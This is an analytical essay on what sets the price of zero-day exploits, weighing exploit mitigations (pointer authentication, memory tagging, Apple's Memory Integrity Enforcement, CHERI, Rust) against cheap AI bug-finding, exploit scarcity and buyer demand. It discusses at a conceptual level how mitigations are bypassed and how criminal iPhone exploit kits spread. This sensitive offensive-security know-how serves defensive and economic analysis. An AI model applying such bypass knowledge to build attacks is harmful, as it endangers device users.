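# Do exploit mitigations and memory safety, rather than bug discovery, set the price of zero-days?

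## What a zero-day buyer pays for, and the competing explanations of the price

A vulnerability, or bug, is a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone break its security rules. An exploit is a program or input that uses such a flaw to do what an attacker wants. A zero-day is either a vulnerability that the vendor does not know of or has not patched, or an exploit for one. Governments and criminals use zero-days against people and organisations that install every update, since older exploits no longer work on them. The trade in zero-days has grown over about twenty years into a billion-dollar international industry, and middlemen now advertise payments of millions of dollars for a working attack on a current phone or browser.

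Finding bugs has meanwhile become cheap. For *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, a company that sells AI bug-finding, ran seven generally available models against one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. No tested model could find the flaw in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July and one for $4 in September. One explanation for the gap between $4 and the price of a finished attack is that buyers pay mainly for getting past the defences in modern devices. If so, cheap discovery alone will not bring prices down. Other explanations fit the same facts and lead to different forecasts.

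### Sellers, brokers and buyers

Much of what outsiders know about this trade comes from interviews. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) consulted about thirty people in and around the trade, many of them anonymously. They estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, and that the number who could learn to do it well is in the low hundreds. An exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work. Some exploit developers work alone and others work in small research firms, which often sell through large defence contractors. The buyers are intelligence agencies, armed forces, police, and spyware companies that package exploits into surveillance products. Software vendors also buy bugs and exploits by paying bounties, which are rewards for reporting them privately, and then fix the flaws.

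A seller without government contacts usually goes to a broker, a company that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* gives the example of Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates. A former official at the US Office of the National Cyber Director told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the going rate may sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the final customer may pay $750,000 to $1 million for an individual bug. But Ellis's *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) cites two former brokers who took commissions of only 15 to 17 percent. A bug would have to pass through a dozen brokers for commissions of that size to add up to such a mark-up, so an intermediary is probably buying at a low price and charging as much as the customer will pay, and production cost explains little of the gap.

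Buyers and sellers both trade with incomplete information. Customers often cannot reveal which product they want to break into, so researchers have to guess. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study of 207 exploits from one private group, Ablon and Bogart (2017) report that one research team said 99 percent of its exploits went to customers, while another said closer to half did. A team that sells only half its exploits has to recover the cost of the others from those sales. Customers generally cannot inspect an exploit before paying. One of Ellis's brokers handled this by paying nothing in advance, a share after about two weeks of validation, and the remainder over three to six months.

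### From bug to full chain

People use "bug" for goods that have little in common commercially. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) distinguish four in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* A candidate report, from a person or a program, describes a suspected security flaw. The flaw becomes an accepted vulnerability once the software's maintainers confirm it. An exploitable vulnerability also has a credible attack path under stated assumptions about the attacker. An exploit chain combines vulnerabilities, techniques and a means of delivery to gain access or control under field conditions. Most candidates are ruled out early. When the AI developer Anthropic submitted 112 reports from one of its models to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities.

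Exploit builders also trade in primitives. A primitive is a limited ability gained from a bug, such as writing to a chosen memory address. An input that crashes a program may not yield a primitive, and a primitive may not lead to a reliable exploit. A full chain joins several exploits to give an outside attacker control of the device. Some chains are zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. DeSombre Bernsen describes firms that go to brokers for the missing pieces of a chain, though not every piece works with the others. She reports that by 2025, a chain was often necessary to achieve any effect at all on a modern enterprise-grade system.

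Ellis adds that the final customer wants access to somebody's messages, location or files. According to a US indictment, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. A customer who buys access has no reason to care whether it came from an exploit, a stolen password or a bribed employee.

This is why Pesoli and colleagues refuse to read price off production cost. They write the price of a good as

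P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

where U is its utility to the buyer, S its scarcity, X its exclusivity and operational constraints, R the legal and disclosure risk, and A the available substitutes. Production cost limits supply, and so works through scarcity, but does not fix the price by itself. They leave the function f unspecified and do not estimate demand, so the formula is a checklist and yields no number. It does block the quick inference from "bugs cost $4" to "attacks will soon cost little more".

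### The mitigation argument

A mitigation is a defence that leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit. Put as a series of steps, the argument that mitigations set the price runs as follows:

1. Bugs in phones and browsers are plentiful, and AI makes them cheaper still to find.
2. With the mitigations on, few of those bugs are of any use to an attacker.
3. The defences stand one behind another, and control of the device takes a success at each.
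4. Reliable full chains therefore stay scarce, however many bugs turn up.
5. Buyers pay for control of the device, so the price follows the scarcity of chains.

Step 1 is fairly safe, though the $4 figure makes it look stronger than it is, because Xint's testers knew the flaw was there. Pesoli and colleagues warn that finding a known bug again is easier than searching a large codebase unguided, where somebody also has to pay for the many runs that fail.

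The argument depends mostly on step 2. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely to enable remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own program on someone else's machine. This seems to contradict a common version of step 2, which holds that AI finds only shallow bugs, ones that are easy to find and give little access by themselves. But a bug that enables remote code execution can still fail against a phone that has several defences behind the flawed component. Supporting step 2 would therefore require measuring how often AI-discovered bugs still work against defended targets.

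For step 3, Ellis claims that modern chains need five or more components, while three were enough five years ago. He also stresses the cost of maintenance, which most public discussion leaves out. Any software update can break any component, and he argues that on the hardest targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of a chain entering service. He relies on paraphrased talks and interviews by Mark Dowd, who used to run an exploit company, and gives no financial accounts to support the figure. Higher maintenance costs for longer chains are still plausible, because more components can break.

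Mitigations seem to raise the cost of supplying zero-days without ending the supply. In the RAND data, the bugs found in 2010 fared worst, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that new mitigations from 2011 onward forced the group to change its techniques. The group still found exploitable bugs in later years.

### Rival explanations

*Good bugs are scarce in themselves.* Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that the value of bugs follows a power law. A flaw that every tool can find is worth almost nothing because vendors fix it within days, while a flaw that only one party can find keeps its full value. People who query the same few AI models get the same bugs. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI bug-finding and benefits if people believe that better discovery is valuable. His main evidence is that broker prices have risen through a decade of better tools, but this fits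 the mitigation argument equally well because defences improved over the same decade.

Vlcek's view makes a distinct prediction about weakly defended targets. He says the most valuable flaw for a typical company is one in an email gateway or a remote-access appliance, and the bug need not be technically spectacular. If rarity and reach set the price, such flaws should be expensive. But TrendAI found that Crowdfense's list offers much less for flaws in edge devices, the appliances at the boundary of a company's network, than for other exploits. This fits poorly with Vlcek's view, although a plentiful supply of such flaws would also explain the low prices.

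Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, instead attributes scarcity to defenders finding the same vulnerabilities as attackers, who are left with only those the defenders missed. When both sides could search only a little of the code, their finds rarely overlapped, and attackers kept most of theirs. AI lets defenders search nearly everything. Chauvin guesses that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, vendors' ability to find bugs easily makes the remaining ones harder to find, even without new mitigations. Vlcek thinks software is nowhere near that point and that each better model finds bugs earlier ones missed, but neither writer has a count of the bugs that remain.

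*Demand and exclusivity set the price.* Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that some government customers will not let a supplier share an exploit with anyone else. These customers are paying for a secret that others could discover at any time. For 2002 to 2016, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and disclose 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year, and that an exploit lives 6.9 years on average. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the name "half-day" for an exploit in code that AI models now search heavily. The vendor does not know of the flaw yet, but the buyer must assume that the exploit will have a shorter life and that a rival is more likely to have it too. d'Antoine expects the supply of such exploits to swing quickly between glut and shortage. On this account, buyers pay for months of secret access, and the difficulty of the work matters only as far as it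 keeps others out.

The RAND study gives the account some support. Once the group had an exploitable vulnerability, it took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit. That much labour doesn't explain a high price well, at least for exploits of that period.

*AI will cheapen bypasses too.* A mitigation bypass is a technique or bug that makes an exploit work even with the mitigation on. The mitigation argument depends on bypasses staying expensive while bugs get cheap. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* gives a reason to doubt that bypasses will stay expensive: an exploit attempt either succeeds or fails, the result is easy to test, and an agent (an AI model that works through a task by itself) can keep trying. Chauvin says that in 2026 models went from rarely producing exploits for real targets to doing so very well. But a pass-or-fail laboratory test does not capture everything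 a government pays for. For instance, it is much harder to score automatically whether an exploit leaves traces that a defender will notice. Ellis adds that on the hardest targets AI helps experts most, because they can tell a promising lead from a merely plausible one.

### A simple cost model

Pesoli and colleagues show how filtering raises costs. They take everything spent on generating candidate reports, validating them and establishing their impact, and divide it by the number that prove both genuine and exploitable. If one bug in fifty is usable, each usable bug carries the cost of forty-nine failures. The model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented round numbers, and applies the same division to an attacker's chain:

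chain cost = sum over stages of (b/s + e)

Here b is the cost of finding a bug, s is the share of bugs usable with the defences on, and e is the engineering cost per stage. If a chain has three stages, with b = $5,000, s = 1/50 and e = $250,000, each stage costs $250,000 in search (b/s) and $250,000 in engineering, so the chain costs $1.5 million.

| Case | b | s | e | Chain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
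| Starting point | $5,000 | 1/50 | $250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Bugs ten times cheaper | $500 | 1/50 | $250,000 | $825,000 |
| Engineering ten times cheaper | $5,000 | 1/50 | $25,000 | $825,000 |
| Both ten times cheaper | $500 | 1/50 | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Usable share ten times lower | $5,000 | 1/500 | $250,000 | $8,250,000 |
| Cheap bugs, lower usable share | $500 | 1/500 | $250,000 | $1,500,000 |

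Cheaper discovery alone can reduce the total only so far, because the engineering would still cost $750,000 even if bugs were free. Under the AI-bypass view, discovery and engineering costs would both fall tenfold, cutting the total by 90%.

Mitigations and discovery are hard to separate as causes of the price because a mitigation can lower the usable share of bugs, s. A mitigation that cuts s tenfold adds $6.75 million to the cost of the chain, all of it spent searching for more bugs. That money would be counted as a discovery cost, even though the mitigation caused it. Cheaper discovery can also offset a mitigation. If b and s both fall tenfold, the cost returns to $1.5 million, so the cost rises only when s falls proportionally faster than b.

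The term b/s also assumes that the bugs never run out. At s = 1/500, an attacker needs on average 500 bugs for each stage. If the code relevant to each stage contains only 200, the chance that even one is usable is about one in three, and the chance of success at all three stages is under 4 percent, whatever the budget. In that case, explaining the price by mitigations and explaining it by the scarcity of good bugs amount to the same thing. The model also leaves out upkeep, and it estimates only what a chain costs to build. A seller with the only working chain can charge far more than that.

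### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that discovery keeps getting cheaper. The explanations then predict these movements in price:

| Explanation | Shallow bugs | Single exploits | Full chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigations | Fall towards zero | Fall, except those that get through a defence | Hold, and rise when vendors ship new defences |
| Scarcity of good bugs | Fall towards zero | Common finds fall; rare ones hold, even in weakly defended software | Hold or rise as vendors fix the good bugs |
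| Demand and exclusivity | Fall towards zero | Fall in heavily searched code, where exploits die sooner | Follow buyers' budgets, the substitutes on offer and the expected life of the chain |
| AI cheapens bypasses | Fall towards zero | Fall | Fall, probably later than single exploits |

The price of shallow bugs should collapse under all four explanations, so a collapse is not evidence for any one of them. Steady or rising prices for full exploit chains would be evidence against the AI-bypass view, but not against the other three. Pesoli and colleagues forecast a layered market of this kind, in which weak reports get cheaper and production-grade chains remain a separate good.

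Distinguishing the remaining three explanations requires more detailed observations. If mitigations set the price, exploit chains should become more expensive soon after a strong new defence ships, and exploits for weakly defended products should stay cheap even when those products are valuable targets. If good bugs are the scarce input, a rare flaw should command a high price with or without defences around it. If exclusivity sets the price, then as exploits stop working sooner, the price of each one may fall while a buyer's yearly bill for continuous access rises, because the buyer has to replace them more often.

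## How the defences work, and what their makers have measured

The mitigation argument holds only if most bugs are useless against a defended device. That depends on which step of an attack each defence blocks and what it leaves open. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes the usual steps on an iPhone. One bug gets the attacker's code running inside the Safari browser, others break out of the browser's confinement, and a last one takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system.

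Many of the bugs involved are memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites a 2024 Google estimate that these bugs make up 75 percent of the vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks. Two kinds matter most here. In a buffer overflow, a program runs past the end of one block of memory into the next. In a use-after-free, it keeps using a block it has already given back, which may by then hold something else.

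### Sandboxes and signed pointers

A sandbox runs risky code, such as the part of a browser that handles web pages, in a process with few permissions. An attacker who takes over that process still cannot read the phone's messages, and needs a second bug to get out, in something the process can reach, such as the kernel. In the cost model of the previous section, a sandbox adds a stage to the chain.

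Pointer authentication (PAC), which Apple introduced with its A12 chip in 2018, acts within a stage. It mainly protects code pointers, the addresses that tell the processor which instructions to run next. Overwriting one is a classic way to turn a memory-safety bug into control of the program. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, the chip computes a signature from the pointer, a secret 128-bit key and, for many pointers, the address where the pointer is stored. It keeps the signature in the pointer's unused top bits and checks it before using the pointer. If the signature is wrong, the program stops. PAC does not prevent the overwriting itself, and an attacker who changes only ordinary data may not need to forge a signature.

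Two iPhone exploit kits that became public in March 2026 show what attackers need to get past these defences. An exploit kit packages one or more chains with code that picks the right one for each visiting device. The older kit, Coruna, holds 23 exploits in five chains. *Google uncovers Coruna iOS Exploit Kit targeting iOS 13–17.2.1* (Paganini, 2026) reproduces a list of them in which PAC bypasses appear separately from the browser bugs. The newer kit, DarkSword, uses six vulnerabilities, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Two of the six are alternative browser bugs for different iOS versions, so an attack on a single phone uses five, which fits Ellis's claim that modern chains need five or more components.

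DarkSword's developers used the same PAC bypass with both browser bugs. The browser bug was the replaceable part, as one would expect from the mitigation argument. But developers can spread the cost of a reusable bypass over several exploits, so until the vendor closes it, PAC adds little to the cost of the next exploit.

### Memory tagging and its odds

Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. When a program asks for memory, the allocator (the software that hands it out) tags the block and puts the same tag in the pointer. The chip compares the two tags on each access. A mismatch crashes the program and leaves a log entry.

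The tags are four bits long, so there are 16 possible values and a random guess matches 1 time in 16. On average, an attacker who guesses causes 15 crashes for each success. An exploit that needs two independent guesses works 1 time in 256, and one that needs three works 1 time in 4,096. Guessing may not help at all with an overflow into the neighbouring block, because the allocator can give adjacent blocks different tags.

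The effect of these odds depends on the attacker. A spy with one target faces a 94 percent chance that the first attempt crashes and leaves evidence. A criminal who tries an exploit with a single guess on 10,000 phones can expect about 625 successes and more than 9,000 crash logs that may help the vendor find the bug. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that some of the malware delivered through DarkSword deletes crash logs, but it can do so only on phones where the exploit worked.

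The 1-in-16 odds also assume that the tags stay secret, since an attacker who can read a tag can match it every time. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* cites published research, StickyTags and TikTag, showing that tags on Google's Pixel phones can be recovered through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time and discards the results it does not need. The original MTE also does not check access to untagged memory such as global variables, and one of its modes reports mismatches late, which gives an attacker a short time to act. Tagging cannot stop an overflow from one field to another inside the same block, because both carry the same tag.

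### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) in September 2025. It runs only on the A19 and A19 Pro chips, found in the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, and on the M5, found in newer Macs. It is always on and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

The first layer is a set of secure allocators, which Apple began to introduce with iOS 15 and which older iPhones also have. They group memory by the type of data it holds. This makes it hard for an attacker with a use-after-free bug to put a different type of object in the freed space, which is usually the aim. But the allocators can only separate whole pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes each on iOS, so they cannot protect small blocks of the same type from one another.

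Tagging covers those small blocks. Apple uses Enhanced MTE, a 2022 revision it worked on with Arm, and runs it only in synchronous mode, where the chip blocks a bad access immediately. An attacker who tries to move from tagged to untagged memory now also needs the right tag. Because the allocators handle everything else, Apple can limit tag checks, which use a lot of computing resources, to the places that need them.

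The last layer keeps the tags secret. A monitor with more privilege than the kernel guards the tag storage, even if an attacker has compromised the kernel. Apple designed the chip so that tag values cannot influence speculative execution, and the system often re-seeds the random generator that picks the tags. Apple says that attackers using Spectre variant 1, a speculative-execution leak, would typically need 25 or more suitable code sequences to exceed 95 percent exploitability.

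Apple's own attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype hardware. It tried to rebuild exploit chains previously used against iPhones, and listed every way to exploit the recent vulnerabilities it thought most likely to survive. The team could not get any of the chains to work again, even by swapping in new bugs. Apple usually assumes that an attacker who loses one memory-safety bug can switch to another, so this is a stronger result than blocking the original bugs. A published chart shows where MIE stops six of the chains. Apple concedes that overflows inside a single allocation can survive, but calls them extremely rare.

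If this holds up, it is good evidence that few existing bugs are usable against the newest iPhones. It also supports Ellis's point about maintenance, since Apple says that most components of a broken chain cannot be reused. But the people who wrote those chains had no reason to avoid a defence that did not yet exist. Apple acknowledges this and tried to address it with its second test. However, Apple's staff chose the bugs, and the company does not say how many they tried or how many hours they spent.

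Six chains are also too few to estimate s, the usable share of bugs in the cost model. Even if they were a random sample, six failures out of six would be compatible with up to 39 percent of such chains surviving, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that fewer than 1 bug in 500 is usable, a tester would have to try about 1,500 bugs without a success. A seller needs only one exploit that works, and in May 2026 the security company Calif announced a kernel exploit that works on an M5 Mac with MIE on. Apple's test therefore shows that a stock of old exploits loses most of its value on new phones, but it is much weaker evidence about the price of an exploit written for those phones.

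### How hardening has held up in Linux

Linux has a longer public record because researchers publish working exploits for it. *SoK*, a review by Hu, Ding and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, compares 121 public exploits for 102 kernel vulnerabilities with 51 hardening measures, as kernel developers call their mitigations. Of these measures, 31 were each bypassed by at least one exploit. The review also divides the attacks into 64 techniques, 23 of which no measure addresses.

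Mitigations differ widely in how many exploits they stop. Randomising the order in which the kernel hands out slots of memory failed against 66 of the 68 exploits it should have hindered. Spreading similar objects over separate pools failed against 19 of 68, and checking where the kernel may jump next failed against at most 6 of 70. The number of mitigations in a product is therefore a poor guide to what an exploit for it should cost.

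The sample is biased in both directions. It contains only exploits that worked, since few people publish an attempt that a mitigation defeated, and this makes hardening look weaker than it is. It also has no exploits from governments or criminals, who may have privately beaten some of the 20 unbeaten measures. Several of those 20 never faced an exploit in the sample, such as the rule that the kernel must not run code from its heap, a general pool of memory. Attackers may have stopped trying to break that rule because it works. The 51 measures do not include memory tagging, and Hu and colleagues excluded Rust as experimental.

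Linux shows that a mitigation can lose its effect once somebody publishes a way around it, because other exploit developers can then reuse the bypass. A new defence may therefore raise exploit prices only temporarily. Apple's tests ended too early to show whether this will happen to MIE.

### CHERI replaces odds with bounds

CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, adds bounds to pointers, which are ordinarily just addresses. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version on Arm's prototype, where a 129-bit pointer has 64 bits for the address, 64 for its bounds and other restrictions, and one that marks it as valid. The hardware checks the bounds on every access. A program can shrink the bounds but not widen them, and tampering with the pointer clears the valid bit. An out-of-bounds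 access fails every time, so an attacker has no 1-in-16 guess to make.

Use-after-free bugs are harder for CHERI to stop, because a pointer to freed memory still has correct bounds. The remedy is revocation, in which the system quarantines freed memory, then finds and invalidates any pointers to it before reusing the space. This adds a lot of overhead in a kernel, which allocates and frees memory very quickly, and the CHERI version of the FreeBSD kernel does not have revocation yet.

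Li and colleagues classified 439 past vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels by whether CHERI would have blocked them. They also compared CHERI with Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory-safety bugs, on a subset of the Linux driver bugs.

| Vulnerabilities | CHERI without revocation | CHERI with revocation | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 439 | 35% | 61% | no figure |
| Linux device drivers only | 38% | 70% | 84% |

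The higher figures for CHERI thus describe a kernel that nobody has built. The bugs that get past CHERI include double frees, uses of uninitialised memory and logic errors. It does block the most severe group, which let an attacker read and write memory at will. An earlier study of desktop software by CHERI's developers, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021), found that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8 percent of past advisories and patches. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), which reports on teams that moved defence software to CHERI, is less favourable. It lists only two of the top ten types of weakness as covered by default, and says that adding protection against use-after-free would probably break compatibility with existing code.

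All of these studies count bugs, but an attacker needs only one that works. If CHERI blocks 61 percent of bugs at random, an attacker has to find about 2.6 times as many, on average, to get a usable one, and cheaper discovery could easily offset that. CHERI would affect the price much more if the remaining 39 percent rarely give control of the machine.

CHERI cannot explain today's prices for phone exploits. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge lists Arm's Morello prototype, a few commercial systems and continuing work on standards. The CHERIoT project, which adapts the design for small embedded devices, announced its first silicon in March 2026. Microsoft's processor core, a 32-bit microcontroller, was certified the same month, according to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT*.

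### Rust shrinks the stock of bugs

Rust acts earlier than any of these defences. Its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, so most memory-safety bugs never get written. It doesn't prevent logic errors or fix the older C and C++ code that remains on every phone.

Google has used Rust in Android long enough to measure the effect. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety bugs fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Their absolute number has fallen too, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), which a rise in other bugs would not explain.

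Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability densities. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one bug is uncertain, but even at the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, Rust's density would still be some 900 times lower. A more serious objection is that researchers have had many more years to search the C and C++ code, though this could hardly explain a gap of that size.

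That one bug was a buffer overflow in an image library. It was in the roughly 4 percent of Android's Rust code where programmers may do things the compiler cannot check. Google fixed it before release. It would have been useless to an attacker on phones with Android's standard allocator, because that allocator puts inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory.

Unlike a mitigation, Rust reduces the number of bugs. In the earlier example of a three-stage chain, with 1 bug in 500 usable, the attacker had a chance of under 4 percent of completing the chain with 200 bugs per stage. With 1,000 bugs per stage, the chance would be about 65 percent. A safer language that cut the number from 1,000 to 200 would therefore make chains far scarcer, even with the same mitigations.

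So if Rust makes exploit chains more expensive, it does so by making bugs scarce. This supports the view that good bugs are the scarce input, and counts partly against the claim that mitigations set the price. But Vander Stoep argues that a high density of bugs weakens even well-designed defences, because attackers can combine flaws to get around them. If he is right, Rust also makes each mitigation harder to bypass.

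### Old phones and new ones

Few phones have tagging, the strongest of these defences, switched on. Google's Pixel phones have had tagging hardware since the Pixel 8 in October 2023, but GrapheneOS complains in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that Android has never used it by default. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, turns tagging on for the kernel and nearly every system process. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* that Google's own Android applies it to a small part of the system, and only for users who choose Advanced Protection. The Pixel 11 went on sale in August 2026 without support for tagging and got it with the December update.

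Concerns about speed and stability may explain some of this reluctance. Google's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* warns that turning on the developer setting for tagging might make a device slower or less stable. Other manufacturers are only starting to adopt tagging. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip supports it, and Android Authority found text in Samsung's software that suggests users may get a switch for it. Even on an iPhone 17, an app that the user installs gets tagging only if its developer opts in, although Apple names messaging and social apps as likely entry points for attackers.

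The Coruna and DarkSword kits target older devices. Coruna covers iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, and DarkSword covers iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Calif reports that, according to Apple's research, MIE disrupts both kits. Their use in the field has not tested this, because the iPhone 17, which has MIE, shipped with iOS 26.

The kits have spread widely on older versions of iOS. Coruna passed from a surveillance vendor's customer in February 2025 to a suspected Russian espionage group that summer, and then to criminals in China. In November 2026 Roshan and Stein, writing for the advertising-security company Confiant, described MoldyRoost, a criminal campaign that delivers kits of the Coruna and DarkSword families through online adverts. They linked it to more than 480 advertising domains aimed at people in over 47 countries. Opening the page behind an advert is enough to infect a vulnerable iPhone, and the malware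 takes passwords, messages, photos and cryptocurrency wallet keys. The operators' software picks a kit by iOS version and has an entry for iOS 26.3, but the leaked code did not include the exploit file for that version.

Much of newer phones' protection against these kits comes from ordinary updates. Apple had fixed all six DarkSword bugs by iOS 26.3, and updating protects a phone from them whether or not its chip supports tagging. MIE is meant to help against bugs that Apple has not found yet. An exploit that criminals now use on anyone who taps an advert may not work on an iPhone 17, so a price for "an iPhone exploit" is hard to interpret without knowing the chip and iOS version.

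## What broker prices and vendor bounties show

Advertised prices for attacks on phones rose greatly while vendors were adding defences. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (Burgess, 2022) gives examples of zero-day listings from 2012. Pesoli and colleagues cite press reports of what the broker Crowdfense offered in 2024.

| Target | Listings in 2012 | Crowdfense's offers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
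| iPhone | $100,000 to $250,000 | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android | $30,000 to $60,000 | up to $5 million |
| Windows | $60,000 to $120,000 | no figure |
| Adobe Reader | $5,000 to $30,000 | no figure |
| Chrome | no figure | up to $3 million |
| Safari | no figure | up to $3.5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | no figure | $3 million to $5 million |

The top of the iPhone price range rose 28-fold in twelve years, or about 32 percent a year. The top of the Android range rose 83-fold, or about 45 percent a year. General inflation explains very little of these increases.

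However, neither column records actual sales. Burgess warns that many expensive deals probably took place in more secretive forums, so the 2012 figures may be too low and the rise exaggerated. Crowdfense's figures are offers to sellers, who will get less if their exploits don't meet the broker's conditions.

The product being priced also changed. An iPhone zero-day in 2012 could have been a single exploit, while the 2024 offers are for exclusive, working attacks. If such an attack needs a chain of five components, $7 million is $1.4 million per component, less than six times the 2012 maximum. By this rough estimate, longer chains account for a factor of five in the 28-fold rise. This part of the increase fits the mitigation argument well, because sandboxes and similar defences made the chains longer.

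### What else could have raised prices

People in the exploit trade also attribute higher prices to defences. Pesoli and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report in which industry participants attribute the price increase to the greater complexity of exploitation and the time it takes. They are in a position to know, but sellers have more reason to justify high prices by the difficulty of the work than by the wealth of their customers.

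Demand grew over the same years. Phones came to hold bank accounts, private messages and location histories, so access to them became more valuable to spies and police. If more governments compete for the same few exploit chains, the price rises even when the chains are no harder to build. The effects of demand and better defences are hard to separate. For example, the top iPhone price was about four times the top Android price in 2012 but only 1.4 times in 2024. Android's defences improved in between, but Android also spread to billions more people.

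Vlcek puts the top of the market at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million today, without naming the brokers. Prices therefore grew about 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2019 and have grown 16 to 20 percent a year since. Apple introduced pointer authentication in 2018, and these figures show no obvious jump after it. But three data points could easily miss a jump that lasted a year or two. Vendors introduced their defences at known dates, so a more detailed price series would help show whether prices jumped after each one.

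Vlcek, whose company sells bug-finding, takes the rise as proof that discovery is not becoming a commodity, and argues that an iPhone chain can cost $9 million because it is so expensive to find. But the $9 million buys a finished attack, including the bypasses and the engineering, so the price cannot show how much of the cost is discovery. Two of his three figures also date from years before AI made bugs easy to find.

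His point about exclusivity is stronger. Secrecy adds to a bug's price, though a secret bug that leaves the attacker stuck in a sandbox is still worth little.

### The premium for secrecy

Google pays up to $250,000 for a full chain against Chrome. It paid the security company XBOW that amount in 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Crowdfense's top offer for Chrome was twelve times as much. An exploit has to get past the same defences whoever buys it, so mitigations cannot explain the difference.

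Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* acknowledges the difference and describes brokers as buying the researcher's silence. A broker's customer can use the exploit until somebody else finds the bug, whereas Google fixes the bug.

Brokers pay more than vendors partly because spies need exploits that work reliably and go unnoticed. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes a 2025 submission that earned Google's top reward with an exploit that worked 70 to 80 percent of the time. Some researchers also accept less money from vendors to be sure that nobody uses their work against dissidents, or to stay out of legal trouble.

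A lawsuit from July 2026 isolates the value of secrecy better. *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-hacking tools to police, sued a former contractor and a rival firm over a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The rival had published the flaw in June. Magnet told the court that this alerted Apple, which might now fix the flaw, and so reduced the flaw's value to customers. Magnet has a reason to stress its losses because it is claiming damages, but the loss it describes came from publication, not from a new defence in the phones. Sellers also cannot always accept an advertised price safely. The same article mentions a former contractor at L3Harris, a US defence company, who received more than seven years in prison for stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian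 broker.

### How long the secret lasts

At the yearly rate of rediscovery in the RAND data, about three-quarters of a stockpile would still be secret after five years.

Those data end in 2016, and vendors now fix bugs much faster. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) describes one Chrome release in October 2026 that fixed 163 memory-corruption and 125 use-after-free bugs. Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Nobody outside the trade knows how many of these fixes broke an exploit that somebody was holding. But while XBOW was building its Chrome exploit chain in August 2026, it learned that Google already knew about one of the bugs, and had to replace it with a spare. That is only one collision, but it happened during a build that took just six days.

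An exploit is worth less to a buyer if it stops working sooner. Suppose a government values access to a certain kind of phone at $1 million a year. Ignoring interest, an exploit that lasts 6.9 years, the RAND average, is worth $6.9 million to that government, and one that lasts six months is worth $500,000. If a chain costs $1.5 million to build, as in the first row of the cost model, nobody will build the short-lived one for this customer. A richer government that values access at $10 million a year would still pay up to $5 million for a six-month chain, and would need two a year.

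So faster discovery by defenders could drive poorer customers out of the market and reduce sales without lowering advertised prices, in which case a price list would not show the change.

### What Google pays for a bypass

Vendors set bounties by policy. Google bases the amount on what it wants researchers to work on and how many reports it expects, and no rival bids against it, so the amount is not a market price. But Google publishes separate rewards for bugs, exploits and bypasses, which broker lists combine.

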